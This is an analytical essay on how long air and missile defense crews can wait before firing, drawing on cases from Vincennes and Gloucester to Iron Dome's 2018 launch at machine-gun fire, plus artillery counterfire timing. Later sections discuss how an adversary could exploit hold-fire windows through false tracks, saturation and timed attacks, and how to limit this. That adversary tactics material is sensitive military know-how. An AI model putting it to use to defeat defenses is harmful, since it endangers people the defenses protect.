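During the Gulf War, on 25 February 1991, Iraqi forces in Kuwait fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles toward the battleship USS Missouri and the ships with her. One fell into the sea. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the other with a Sea Dart missile. Her crew had about 90 seconds to decide what the track was.

The track was ambiguous because American A-6 attack aircraft had been returning from Kuwait along the same route. They flew at about the speed of a Silkworm and looked similar on radar, and their pilots didn't always have their IFF on. Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley, who ran the ship's air defense, suspected a missile almost at once. He had a second radar measure the track's height, and it read about 1,000 feet. The A-6s usually returned at 2,000 to 3,000 feet. Riley then ordered the shot.

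Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts decide under pressure, later examined the case. Riley couldn't explain his first suspicion. Experts who reviewed the recordings saw no difference between this track and an A-6's in those first seconds, and some thought he had been lucky. Klein proposed that echoes from the land hid low objects for longer than higher ones, so the missile appeared farther from the coast than the aircraft usually did and seemed to be moving unusually fast. If he is right, Riley recognized the missile because he had watched many A-6s return.

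That explanation came afterwards, and Riley may have been lucky. The height measurement is stronger evidence of sound judgment because he deliberately made a check that could have shown he was wrong. If the measured height had been 2,500 feet, he would have had a good reason to keep holding fire. The check took part of the 90 seconds but left enough time for the Sea Dart to reach the missile.

Another ship in the group fired without any such decision. Missouri had launched chaff, clouds of metallic strips that return strong radar echoes and can draw a missile away. According to a later Pentagon report on depleted uranium in the war, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, which was in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit Missouri, two to three miles away, without injuring anyone. The gun fires four rounds in less than a tenth of a second, too fast for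 any operator to have stopped the burst.

Jarrett and Stark were sister ships with the same gun. Jarrett's was in automatic mode and mistakenly fired a burst that put four small holes in a battleship. Stark's was not in automatic mode, and its failure to fire contributed to 37 deaths. This comparison favors automatic mode for a gun of such short range during a missile attack, though it would do so less if Jarrett's burst had crossed the path of a helicopter.

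### Which differences mattered

| Case | Time available | What the crew learned in that time | If nobody acted | Who fired | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | About 220 s | A wrong IFF reply, a wrong report of descent, no radio answer | Hold | Captain | 290 dead |
| PS752, 2020 | 45 s to the first launch; about 30 s more if the operator gave up the second shot | No reply from the coordination center | Hold, under the rules | Operator | 176 dead |
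| Gettysburg, 2024 | Not public for the first shot; about a minute between launches | Warnings of friendly fire, after the first shot | Hold | Captain | One jet lost, one near miss |
| Stark, 1987 | About 135 s from the first Exocet launch | No radio answer, then a lookout's warning | Hold | Nobody | 37 dead |
| Gloucester, 1991 | About 90 s | Height from a second radar | Hold | Officer | Missile destroyed |
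| Jarrett, 1991 | Seconds at most | Nothing that stopped the gun | Fire | Phalanx | Four hits on Missouri, no deaths |

The length of the wait explains little about whether the decision was right. Rogers had more than twice as long as Riley and was wrong. Riley used his time to get a measurement that could distinguish between the two explanations he was considering. The crews of Vincennes and Stark and the operator in Tehran all spent time waiting for replies that never came.

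It also mattered whether the crew still thought the target might be friendly or civilian, because a crew that has ruled this out has no reason to look for evidence of it, however much time remains. Riley expected missiles, but he also expected A-6s on that route. Gettysburg's crew thought every jet was already back on the carrier. The operator in Tehran expected cruise missiles and saw a target come from the right direction for one.

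In all three wrongful shootdowns here, the weapon would not have fired unless a person chose to fire it, but that default didn't save the aircraft because the crews had convinced themselves that they faced a threat. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 began with a wrong label from the computer, whereas aboard Vincennes and in Tehran people mislabeled the target themselves, so requiring human approval added no independent check.

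A crew can also convince itself to fire when there is no threat. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* describes a night exercise aboard the American carrier USS Saratoga in October 1992. The officer directing the exercise asked an operator how soon he would be ready, and a minute later gave an order that he meant as part of the drill but the operators thought was real. More than two and a half minutes after the officer's first question, they fired two live missiles, which hit a Turkish destroyer and killed five of her crew. Everyone had time to ask whether this was still the exercise, but each side thought it already knew, much like the officer who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003.

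### Holds that leave no record

These cases are a poor sample of what crews do with the time they have. Investigators reconstruct the engagement second by second when a crew shoots down an airliner, but usually nobody writes a report when a crew doubts a track, waits, and sees an airliner turn onto its normal route.

Judging by investigations alone could make waiting look useless even when it prevents most wrong shots. Suppose that crews mistake 100 friendly aircraft for threats. They would shoot at 50 if they fired at once, but they shoot at 10 because they wait and check. Waiting has prevented 80 percent of the wrong shots, but investigators would find ten cases in which a crew waited and fired anyway, and perhaps none of the 40 in which waiting saved an aircraft.

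Some successful decisions to hold fire became public only because another crew fired. The judgment aboard USS Sides is known from the Vincennes investigation, and the third Super Hornet, which Gettysburg did not fire on, appears in the investigation of the ship's shots at the other two. If the Tor's radar was on that morning in Tehran, its crew let four airliners pass before Flight 752, but nobody has published what the crew thought those aircraft were. By the time of the Gettysburg shootdown, the Houthis had tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times. Crews must have rejected doubtful tracks during those attacks, but the public record mostly covers the missiles and drones they shot down.

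Unnecessary shots can also go unnoticed. If a ship fires at a false track over empty sea, it hits nobody, and its crew may even believe they destroyed a missile. Failures to fire are easier to count when the missile hits the ship, as happened to Stark, but if the missile misses, the failure may go unrecorded too.

Accident reports therefore can't show what share of false tracks crews reject during a wait, and that share helps determine whether waiting is worth a lost shot. To measure it in real operations, navies and armies would have to record every track that a crew seriously considered engaging but let go, how long the decision took, and what evidence settled it. Airlines already collect near-miss reports in much the same way. Crews would report more honestly if they could admit to almost firing on friendly forces without risking their careers.

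## Is there any time to wait against rockets and mortars?

A rocket fired from 10 km away lands in about 45 seconds, roughly the time the operator in Tehran took to fire his first missile. A mortar bomb fired from 4 km away can land in under 30 seconds. In that time the defenders have to detect the round, work out where it will land and get an interceptor to it. They may also fire back at the launcher, and they can often wait longer to do that.

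### The time left to decide

Ignoring air resistance, a round fired at 45 degrees with speed v travels a distance R = v²/g and stays in the air for √2 × v/g seconds, where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 meters per second squared. Combining the two gives

T ≈ √(2R/g)

The flight takes about 29 seconds at 4 km, 32 at 5 km and 45 at 10 km. For a launch at another angle θ, the quantity under the root is multiplied by tan θ. Mortars normally fire more steeply than 45 degrees. A bomb fired at 70 degrees takes 47 seconds to cover 4 km, while a rocket fired at 20 degrees takes 17 seconds.

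Two defenses against such rounds are Iron Dome, an Israeli missile system, and the land-based Phalanx, a Navy gun mounted on a trailer. Public descriptions of both include few timings. According to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*, Iron Dome's computer compares over 800 possible intercepts for each threat within a few seconds. The table allows 3 seconds for this and assumes that the radar needs another 5 seconds to form a track. It also assumes that the interceptor averages 700 meters per second, like the ship's interceptor in the earlier example, and that it has to hit the rocket 10 seconds before the rocket would land.

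The gun can hit the incoming round later, in this example 3 seconds before impact. Kenney (2012), in *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*, writes that the gun fires hundreds of shells at each target. At 75 shells a second, 3 seconds of firing uses 225. The table is based on an assumed average shell speed of 1,000 meters per second.

| Seconds | Fired from 4 km | From 5 km | From 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
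| Flight of the round at 45 degrees | 28.6 | 31.9 | 45.2 |
| Tracking and calculation | −8.0 | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| Iron Dome: interceptor flight and 10 s margin | −12.4 | −12.7 | −14.0 |
| **Left to decide, Iron Dome** | **8.2** | **11.2** | **23.2** |
| Phalanx: firing, shell flight and 3 s margin | −6.6 | −6.6 | −6.9 |
| **Left to decide, Phalanx** | **14.0** | **17.3** | **30.3** |

The gun leaves more time because it stops the round closer to the base, but a crew that uses all of that time gets only one attempt. A flat shot leaves much less time. Against the rocket fired at 20 degrees from 4 km, the Phalanx operator would have 2 or 3 seconds, and Iron Dome would have to launch about 4 seconds before its computer finished its calculations.

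### What the operators do

Iron Dome's display shows each threat's predicted impact point and a recommended intercept. Defense Update describes a semi-automatic procedure in which the system prompts the operator for permission, fires as soon as it is given, and holds fire if there is no response. The operator can also choose a different plan.

The land-based Phalanx can operate autonomously or with a person in the loop, according to *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars* (Martin, 2007), a briefing from the gun's manufacturer at the time. Its engagement sequence includes the same "recommend fire" step as on a ship. In the Army's version, Kenney reports, a human operator certifies the target before the gun fires.

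Certifying the target may not delay fire, because the gun can't reach the round for much of its flight. If the gun opens fire at 2 km, a mortar bomb fired from 4 km at 45 degrees comes within reach about 16 seconds after launch. The radar and computer need the first 8 seconds, which leaves the operator about 8 seconds to certify the target without delaying the first shell.

In Kenney's account, though, the loudspeakers sound the warning after the operator has certified the target, so each second of checking leaves soldiers one second less to take cover. A base could avoid this by sounding the alarm at once and making only the gun wait. But that would cause more false alarms, and after enough of them some soldiers would stop taking cover.

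Operators at Bagram, an American air base in Afghanistan, had good reason to believe an alarm. HeraldNet's *Gatling guns protect U.S. Afghan bases from rockets* reports that attacks had historically come about every other day. If a convincing false track appeared once every 1,000 hours, as in the earlier example, about 95 percent of alarms would have been real. The commander of the base's guns called an attack "very, very quick" from start to finish.

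Aircraft were the main reason for caution at such a base, and some of the measures that protect them take no time during an attack. Martin lists sectors where the gun will not engage, which crews can program in advance and change as needed. The Army's command software also checks for friendly aircraft nearby. *Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control*, a data sheet from the software's maker, Northrop Grumman, explains that the check has to cover where each aircraft could be throughout the engagement, not just where it is when the order comes. A helicopter flying at 70 meters per second moves about 250 meters while the gun fires and the last shells reach the target.

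The ammunition also makes a wrong shot less dangerous. The Navy's standard shells could kill people when they fall on land, so the land-based gun uses shells that destroy themselves in the air if they miss. Martin claims that this eliminates collateral damage, while Kenney says only that it reduces injuries on the ground. Either way, a shot at a false track over an empty sector does little harm, which favors firing quickly.

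### Waiting to see where the round will land

A few seconds of tracking can save an interceptor even when the rocket is real. Once the radar has measured the rocket's position and velocity after its motor stops, the computer can calculate where it will land. If that is an empty field, the defense can let the rocket fall, as Iron Dome normally does. The defender loses nothing by waiting as long as there is still time to launch an interceptor once the predicted impact point is clear.

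The predicted impact point becomes more accurate as the radar collects more measurements. Because range depends on the square of the speed, a 1 percent error in speed moves the predicted impact of a 10 km shot by about 200 meters. A one-degree error in direction moves it about 175 meters sideways. Errors of this size matter for a rocket heading for the edge of a town, but hardly at all for one heading for the middle of a desert. The crew should therefore rule out rockets that will miss by a wide margin as early as possible, and keep refining the predictions for the rest until the last moment an interceptor can be launched.

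In August 2021, on the last day of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, attackers fired five rockets at the Kabul airfield. Defense Daily reports that the land-based Phalanx destroyed one, three landed outside the airfield, and one landed inside without harming anyone. A defense that engaged only rockets bound for the airfield would have needed to stop two. It is unclear from the Pentagon's account whether the gun held fire on the rocket that landed inside because of where it was going to land, or failed to stop it.

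Impact prediction is best at keeping the system from firing at rounds that would do no harm. It is less useful against false tracks, because a false track that happens to point at a village, rather than a field, looks like a serious threat. Prediction can also fail with harmless rounds, as in 2016, when Iron Dome fired at mortar shells that were falling outside Israel, according to The Conversation's *As missiles fly, a look at Israel's Iron Dome interceptor*.

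### Iron Dome and the machine guns

Late on 25 March 2018, Iron Dome batteries fired several salvos of interceptors although nobody had fired a rocket. Hamas, which ruled Gaza, was holding a large live-fire military exercise. Iron Dome's radar picked up machine-gun fire, and the system identified it as rockets heading for the Israeli community of Zikim, just north of Gaza. Sirens sounded in Sderot and nearby districts, and thousands of people ran to shelters.

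The Israeli army had raised Iron Dome's sensitivity because of demonstrations planned in Gaza over the following weeks, according to *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* (Ahronheim, 2018). Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defenses, blamed the launch on "over-sensitivity" and denied any human or technical error. He said the track had behaved like a ballistic missile in every way.

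He also said his soldiers had five seconds to decide, because the range was only 5 km. The estimate above gives 11 seconds for that range. A launch at about 34 degrees instead of 45, or a slower radar track, would reduce that to five, so his figure is believable.

The soldiers apparently had to approve the launch, since Haimovich praised the battery commander's decision to intercept. But they had little information to check the label against. Bullets are light and slow down much faster than rockets, so a few more seconds of tracking might have revealed the mistake, but waiting would have used up the crew's five seconds.

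Reports of how many interceptors they fired vary from 10 to dozens:

| Source | Interceptors | Price of each |
|---|---|---|
| Ahronheim | 10 | $50,000 |
| Guttman (2018), in *IDF official* | 10 | $100,000 |
| The War Zone's *Watch Iron Dome Accidentally Launch 11 Interceptors At Machine Gun Fire* | 11 in the headline, 12 in the text | $50,000 |
| The Jewish Chronicle's *Iron Dome detected machine gun fire across the border, officials say* (2018) | More than a dozen | Not given |
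| Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing* | About 20 | $50,000 |

The number of interceptors fired was probably between 10 and 12. The War Zone counted salvos of five, three and four in videos, but the videos may show the same launch twice. Gross wrote for The Times of Israel, but the paper's media review (The Times of Israel, 2018) gave 10 interceptors, not 20. Business Insider shows that the claims of dozens came from social media. Ten interceptors at $50,000 each cost half a million dollars, and Guttman and Gross both reach a million by doubling either the number of interceptors or the price.

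Haimovich said the army took no chances with civilians and that cost played no part in the decision. He added that when the track appeared, he didn't care whether it was a mortar, a rocket or heavy machine-gun fire.

This argument is strong for the first interceptors. Suppose a rocket reaching Zikim would do $10 million of harm on average, interceptors stop nine rockets in ten, and engaging costs $500,000. Firing is worth the money if the chance that the rocket is real is above about 6 percent. Few commanders would put the chance lower than that with five seconds left and a track pointing at a village.

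Zitun, in *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*, quotes Haimovich as saying that he would intercept threats in quiet times that he wouldn't in an emergency. This is the opposite of the earlier advice to hold fire on doubtful tracks in peacetime. But here, if the airspace is clear, a wrong shot mainly wastes interceptors, and a battery can spare those more easily on a quiet night than during a long bombardment.

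His argument is weaker for the later salvos. The War Zone describes them as coming in rapid succession but gives no intervals. If the first five interceptors had already failed to find a target when the crew fired the next three, the crew had useful evidence that they either didn't see or didn't use. The army's account gives five seconds for the decision but doesn't specify how many separate decisions there were.

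Besides using up interceptors, false alarms may make people who run to shelters for nothing take the next siren less seriously, Gross points out. In a smaller false alarm months later, Iron Dome fired an interceptor after what the army called "an incorrect identification", The Jerusalem Post reported, and sirens again sounded when there was no rocket.

### The tank fire that night

The tank fire may have been the more serious mistake. That night Israeli tank shells hit two Hamas positions in northern Gaza, which Zitun describes as observation posts. According to The Jewish Chronicle, officials realized within a few minutes that something was wrong, but by then tanks had begun firing and jets had taken off for a heavier attack.

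Forty minutes after the sirens, the army acknowledged that there had been no launches. Residents had at first believed the system had stopped every rocket, because explosions lit up the sky and nothing landed in Israel. Analysts then saw from the data that all the explosions came from interceptors destroying themselves after failing to find a target. People in Gaza denied firing rockets, and Israeli intelligence already thought that Hamas didn't want a major escalation.

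Zitun writes that news of the tank fire came about two hours after the interceptions. This needn't contradict The Jewish Chronicle, since the army could have announced it long after the tanks fired. If the tanks fired in the first minutes, they were responding to rockets that didn't exist, but if they fired after the forty minutes, the army already knew there had been no rockets and was punishing Hamas for the machine-gun fire. The army's statement that it took any fire toward Israel seriously fits the second explanation. Gross thought the army may have mistakenly believed that Hamas had aimed the gunfire at Israel.

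Either way, the tanks didn't face the five-second limit. An observation post stays where it is, so the army could have shelled the same posts an hour later if the rockets had turned out to be real.

### How long return fire can wait

Gunners returning fire usually have minutes, rather than the seconds available to intercept a rocket before it lands, because their fire only has to reach the launcher before it leaves. Some launchers leave very quickly, though.

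In *Red + blue fight club* (2018), an issue of the US Army's artillery bulletin *Fires*, trainers Taylor and Hojnicki add up the standard times for an American brigade. The radar crew takes 10 to 60 seconds to process a detection. The battalion's fire direction center, which turns the target's location into instructions for the guns, takes 35 seconds. The battery takes 35 to 45 seconds and the gun crew 30 to 60, depending on the gun. The total is 110 to 200 seconds, not counting the time to check that no friendly troops or aircraft are in the way.

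The returning shell takes another 45 seconds to reach a target 10 km away. The next table combines the fastest American standard, 155 seconds including the flight, with the departure times the trainers list for several weapons. It assumes each weapon leaves as soon as it has fired once.

| Launcher | Time to leave | When the first shell lands |
|---|---|---|
| 2S9 or G6 self-propelled gun | 60 s | 95 s too late |
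| BM-21 truck-mounted rocket launcher | 120 s | 35 s too late |
| D-20 towed howitzer | 150 s | 5 s too late |
| 2S12 mortar or Smerch rocket launcher | 180 s | 25 s to spare |
| D-30 towed howitzer | 210 s | 55 s to spare |

A 20-second check makes no difference against the first three weapons, which would be gone anyway, or the last two, which would still be there after it. A 40-second check would let the mortar escape but not the D-30. Real units are much slower. At the American training center in Hohenfels, Germany, brigades took an average of about 12 minutes from detecting a launcher to shooting at it, several times as long as any weapon in the table needs to leave.

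The trainers estimate that 18 guns firing 54 rounds between them remain exposed for 7 minutes, including 6 minutes to pack up and leave. Three guns firing the same number of rounds remain exposed for 18 minutes because each gun has to fire more of them. Counterfire after 12 minutes could still hit the three guns, but the group of 18 would have left.

Taylor and Hojnicki blame the 12 minutes on slow clearance, missing guidance from headquarters about which targets to attack, and undermanned teams that didn't know their software. Most of that time didn't go to checking whether the target was real, so a commander who wants faster return fire could train those teams first and keep a short check of the target.

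### Review points in the software

American units use software called the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, or AFATDS, to match targets with weapons and send fire missions to the guns. Units can set intervention points, where a mission stops until someone reviews it. Without one, a mission that meets the commander's criteria can go straight to the next step. Against an urgent target such as a missile launcher, the software can select a weapon in seconds without human help.

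At an intervention point, a mission goes no further until someone responds, so the system holds by default. But the same mission may stop at brigade, battalion and battery. Three 20-second reviews take a minute, and the battery's reviewer probably has no more evidence than the brigade's. One review by someone who can compare the radar with other sensors would take less time and catch more errors.

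Gun crews can also calculate, aim and load while headquarters checks the target, and wait only for the final order. A check lasting a minute and a half then needn't delay the first shell. The danger is that a crew fires too early, as happened in 2003, when an officer's order to get ready was enough to fire Patriot missiles. Everyone on the guns has to know that they are still waiting for an order.

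In the exercises at Hohenfels, units without guidance from headquarters often leave the choice of weapon and effect to the software's default settings, which the trainers call "routinely insufficient". A unit that also leaves its review points at the default may not know which missions will stop for human review.

Taylor and Hojnicki recommend a quick-fire channel, a direct link from the radar to a battery reserved for return fire. It saves time by removing the stops between them, but it also removes people who might have noticed a false track. That tradeoff is reasonable in a war, when shells are landing and the battery fires into enemy territory. On a quiet border, the one remaining stop should be a person who can ask whether anything has landed.

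### Further salvos

The best argument against waiting is that the launcher may fire again. On 20 August 2015, one 14.5 mm shell from North Korea hit an empty hillside in the South. South Korean radar detected it at 3:52 p.m., according to Army Recognition's *Brief exchange of shells* (2015), and the South later fired back dozens of shells. In *Another 48 Hours*, Kim (2015) was concerned that the military had taken some time to locate the source of the fire and more time to decide what to do. He warned that if North Korea's artillery were firing at full force, such a delay would be long enough for serious damage to Seoul.

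That is a real danger in a full bombardment, but in this case only one shell had hit a hillside. If the South had responded to a radar error, it could have started the bombardment that Kim feared. In another case, the South took 30 minutes to respond to gunfire from the North toward a South Korean guard post. The Belfer Center's *South Korea's Late Response* treats this delay as a problem of preparation. Half an hour is far too long to catch a mobile launcher, but if the aim is to punish the other side by hitting a fixed post, the delay does little harm except to make the response look slow.

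We can compare the two risks with the earlier rule. Suppose a one-minute check would expose half of all false attacks, and a real launcher fires one salvo a minute. Suppose also that immediate return fire has a 30 percent chance of preventing the next salvo. If q is the chance that the attack is false, W the harm of shelling someone by mistake and H the harm done by one salvo, the gunners should wait if

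0.5 × q × W > 0.3 × (1 − q) × H

If one reported attack in ten is false, waiting is better when wrongful return fire would do more than 5.4 times as much harm as a salvo. It could easily do that much harm on a tense border, where a mistake could start a war. If only one report in a thousand is false, as might happen in the middle of a war, the threshold rises to about 600 times, and the gunners should usually fire.

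A working defense reduces the harm each salvo does, and therefore the harm of waiting. The Conversation reports an Israeli claim that Iron Dome intercepted 92 percent of the rockets and shells it engaged. At that rate, H falls to 8 percent of its former value and the ratio falls from 5.4 to about 0.4. Critics dispute the claim, and one American analyst put the effective rate at 30 to 40 percent. At 35 percent, the ratio falls only to 3.5, so an army that overestimates its defense will wait longer than it should.

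Interception also destroys some of the evidence the gunners need. Without a defense, a real rocket leaves a crater within a minute. When interceptors fire, there may be no crater even if the rocket was real. The army then has to check what the interceptors hit, if anything, as the Israeli analysts did in 2018. If the army had required either a confirmed impact or an interceptor's record of a hit before returning fire, the tanks would have waited a few minutes and would not have fired in response to a rocket attack that never happened.

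## Can an adversary exploit the wait?

In March 2018, Iron Dome mistook machine-gun fire for rockets, and Israeli tanks shelled two Hamas positions. Nobody appears to have meant to trigger the system, but someone who wanted Israel and Hamas to fight could try to cause the same sequence. A longer wait makes this harder, but it also helps an attacker who has real missiles and knows the defense will hold its fire for some seconds.

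### Catalytic provocation

During the Cold War, strategists feared that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They called this catalytic war, because a chemical catalyst starts a reaction without being changed by it. *Catalytic War* (DGreat1, 2008), a post on a military forum, quotes a definition by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, in which a third country "tries to touch off a war between the major powers".

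A catalytic provocation can also begin with conventional weapons. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes a country that sees tension rising between two nuclear-armed adversaries and starts a crisis between them because it expects to benefit. The country may be able to stay anonymous in the confusion.

Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that provoking a nuclear war between two countries is becoming a plausible alternative to getting a nuclear weapon. His summary for West Point's Modern War Institute, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, explains that a group could use faked video, false data or a cyberattack to convince a government that its rival was about to strike. In a "double-sided" attack, the group would hit both countries and make each blame the other.

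Johnson says his three detailed scenarios are fictional. His closest real example is from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defense minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too, and the Israeli defense ministry then said the report was false. The incident shows that a minister can believe a false report, but he only responded with a tweet, and nobody had to decide within seconds.

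Johnson acknowledges that no catalytic nuclear war has ever happened. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) warns that a clean record doesn't prove the danger was low, because governments may have resisted strong pressure to escalate. It judges that AI and autonomous weapons in proxy wars are "somewhat likely" to make a war between great powers more probable. It leaves some counterarguments unresolved, including that a patron who can deny involvement may find it easier to back down.

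There also appears to be no public case of a third party tricking an automatic air defense into shooting down an aircraft. The false tracks of 2003 and 2018 were accidents, but they show that a false track can make a defense fire, which is part of what a provocateur would need.

### Which provocations a wait defeats

A wait works best against brief signals. Suppose that accidental bursts of interference last 3 seconds on average and are equally likely to end at any moment. A 10-second wait will outlast all but about 4 percent of them. But an adversary who creates a false signal deliberately can try to keep it going for 11 seconds. If they succeed, extra looks by the same radar won't expose it, and the wait helps only if the crew uses the time to check another sensor that the false signal doesn't reach.

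A false signal alone gives a provocateur little, because an interceptor that finds no target over open sea kills nobody. A crisis would start only if the defense hit a real aircraft or ship, or if the defending army returned fire at someone.

Suppose a third party fires a real rocket from country B into country A as a provocation. A's air defense battery should intercept it without waiting, because more seconds of tracking will only confirm that the rocket is real and came from B. A's gunners should wait before firing back, because their radar can locate the launcher but can't show who ordered the launch. Finding that out may take hours or days.

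*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI could make some attacks much harder to trace, for example by spreading disinformation about who carried them out. This would weaken deterrence, because aggressors who don't expect to get caught have less to fear. A's government would also wait longer to learn who was responsible, and might never find out. For *Infinite Potential* (2025), Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran crisis exercises about an attack of unclear origin. Participants wanted fast cyber analysis, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before a crisis began.

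The size of an attack can also help show whether it is what it appears to be. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre describes the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a new satellite system reported five American nuclear missiles. Petrov doubted the system and thought a real first strike would be much larger. He called the early-warning radar stations, which had detected nothing, and reported a malfunction. A provocateur with limited resources might also launch a small attack that makes little military sense, so a commander who sees one has a reason to ask who sent it before returning fire.

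### Attacks timed to the wait

Kahn described a choice between a nuclear force that could survive any attack but carried a 1 percent risk of starting a war by accident, and one that was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. Most people chose the second, according to *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010). A hold-fire window involves a similar choice, but a wrong shot by a ship's gun does far less harm than an accidental nuclear war, so the system that seems safer from accidents isn't always the better one.

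A fixed wait is the easiest to exploit. In the earlier examples, a crew could wait 20 seconds against a subsonic missile and still have time for two shots. Against a supersonic missile, the same wait would leave no time for any shot, because the crew could hold fire for only 17 seconds. An attacker who learned about the wait would have good reason to use the faster missile.

The defense can avoid this by basing the wait on each track's latest launch time instead of using one fixed wait for all tracks. A crew that wanted to keep its second shot could then wait up to 4 seconds for the supersonic missile and up to 64 for the subsonic one. Knowing this rule helps an attacker much less. The defense still needs a good estimate of the missile's speed and distance, so it should end the wait a few seconds early if either is uncertain.

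### Saturation and false alarms

An attacker can also undermine the wait by giving the crew more tracks than it can check. In the earlier example, one operator had time to judge only eight of twelve tracks. If one of the twelve is a friendly aircraft and the operator picks tracks at random, the aircraft has a one-in-three chance of going unchecked.

When the window expires, the system's default setting determines what happens to the four unchecked tracks. A system that needs approval to fire lets all four through, which helps an attacker with real missiles, while one that fires unless someone objects shoots at all four, which helps a provocateur who wants it to hit the friendly aircraft. The operator can reduce both dangers by checking the most doubtful tracks first and letting the computer handle the obvious missiles.

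Saturating a defense may get cheaper. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes a RAND report arguing that AI-enabled robots could let a country field a larger force for less money. The report also predicts software that coordinates swarms of decoys to hide the real force. These are forecasts, but a defense that can check only eight tracks would already have trouble with a large raid by ordinary drones.

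Repeated false alarms work more slowly. Suppose a crew normally gets two alarms a month, one of them real, and an adversary causes 18 more false ones. The chance that an alarm is real falls from 50 percent to 5 percent. Suppose also that a wrong shot would do a fifth as much harm as a missed missile. Under the rule used earlier for the supersonic missile, the crew should fire early at 50 percent but not fire at all at 5 percent. The false alarms can therefore lead even an alert crew that calculates correctly to hold fire.

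An adversary who causes 18 false alarms probably has a purpose, so it is a mistake to treat them as random. If such a surge multiplies the odds of a real attack by ten, the chance that the next alarm is real rises from 5 percent to about 34 percent, and the best choice is to wait, check and then fire. Crews therefore need to know why earlier alarms were false. Once technicians have traced a false alarm to a faulty cable and replaced the cable, that alarm shouldn't make anyone doubt the next one, but a series of unexplained alarms should make the crew more watchful.

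### Secret and variable waits

A commander could keep the length of the wait secret, but an adversary may work it out by watching how the defense reacts over months or years. According to Wohlstetter, Kahn made a similar point about arms treaties, that inspectors have to settle on their methods when the treaty begins, while a cheater has the life of the treaty to find a way around them. Officers also disclose timings. An Israeli general announced that the Iron Dome crew in 2018 had five seconds, and American captains have told reporters how long they had to judge Houthi missiles.

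Secrecy can also confuse the defenders. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready in 2003 either didn't know or had forgotten what the system would do next. If crews and neighboring units don't know how long a system will wait, more of them could make similar mistakes.

A random wait is harder to defeat than a secret fixed one, but it can let more missiles through even when the average wait is the same. Against the supersonic missile, a fixed wait of 4 seconds always leaves the crew two shots, and a real missile gets through 4 percent of the time. A random wait of 0 to 8 seconds also averages 4 seconds, but the crew loses its second shot half the time, and a real missile gets through 12 percent of the time.

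In return, a deliberate false signal that lasts 5 seconds now outlasts the wait 62.5 percent of the time instead of every time. That could be worthwhile if longer signals are difficult to produce. But if an adversary can sustain one for 8 seconds, it will always outlast the random wait, and the ship will have tripled its risk from real missiles for no benefit. An adversary who managed to time just nine waits could also roughly estimate the upper limit, since the longest of them would be 7.2 seconds on average.

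Random waits make more sense when the defense has time to spare. Against the subsonic missile, any wait between 20 and 60 seconds leaves time for two shots, so varying the wait within that range doesn't lose a shot in this example. The operator should still know when the wait will end, so they can tell whether there is time to finish an 8-second check.

### Conditions that end the wait early

Automatic release is a rule that ends or shortens the wait when the system detects a large attack. In the earlier example, a crew that wanted one shot at each of four supersonic missiles arriving together could hold fire for only about 2 seconds. A 4-second wait leaves time for only three shots, so the rule should end that wait when a fourth missile appears.

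If the rule ended the wait only at six missiles, an attacker who knew this could send four, and one would arrive before the ship could fire at it. With the limit at four, an attacker gains little by sending three, because the crew has time for one shot at each. A threshold based on launch times therefore gives an attacker less to exploit than a round number does.

A provocateur would try to reach the threshold that ends the wait. If a mislabeled friendly aircraft is already on the screen, three false tracks would be enough. The system could count a track only after a second radar confirms it. If that radar mistakenly confirmed one false track in ten and its errors were independent, it would confirm all three only once in a thousand times. But a single source that misled both radars would produce all three confirmed tracks at once.

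A confirmed attack is a better reason to shorten the wait, because the next track is more likely to be a missile. But a third party can create this condition by firing one real rocket, and the defense will then be quicker to shoot at whatever appears next, including a returning friendly aircraft. The shootdown of Flight 752 showed that high alert can be dangerous even when nobody has planned a provocation.

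| What ends or shortens the wait | How a provocateur could cause it | How an attacker could avoid it | A way to limit the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many tracks at once | Add false tracks | Send fewer missiles | Count only tracks that a second sensor confirms |
| A confirmed attack | Fire one real rocket | Put the main effort into the first strike | Shorten the wait only for similar tracks from the same direction |
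| A high alert | Spread a false warning | Attack during a quiet period | End the alert automatically unless someone renews it |
| A lost link to headquarters | Interfere with the link | Leave the link working | Require other evidence of an attack |

Time limits help with all four conditions. If a single rocket triggers a shorter wait that stays in force for 10 minutes instead of 6 hours, friendly aircraft spend one thirty-sixth as long at extra risk. An attacker could let the 10 minutes pass, but the defense would then return to its normal wait and be no worse off than before.

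### Flash wars and trading halts

Scharre worries that automated forces could also escalate against each other without anyone intending it. He told 80,000 Hours that militaries feel pressure to match an opponent's speed even if they distrust their own machines, and that this could produce a "flash war" too fast for people to control.

The term "flash war" comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, the Dow Jones index fell more than 9 percent in five minutes after a large sale of futures contracts set off rapid trading between algorithms. Human investors worsened the fall by selling too. Exchanges already had circuit breakers that stopped all trading when the main indexes moved too fast, and they later added breakers for single stocks.

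Like a hold-fire window, a trading halt gives people time to find out whether a signal means anything. But an exchange can stop every trader at once, and no one can do that to two opposing armies. Scharre warned in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack such fail-safes. Johnson, in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, notes that there is no authority above governments to enforce shared rules, and lists missile defense among the areas where a flash crash would be especially alarming.

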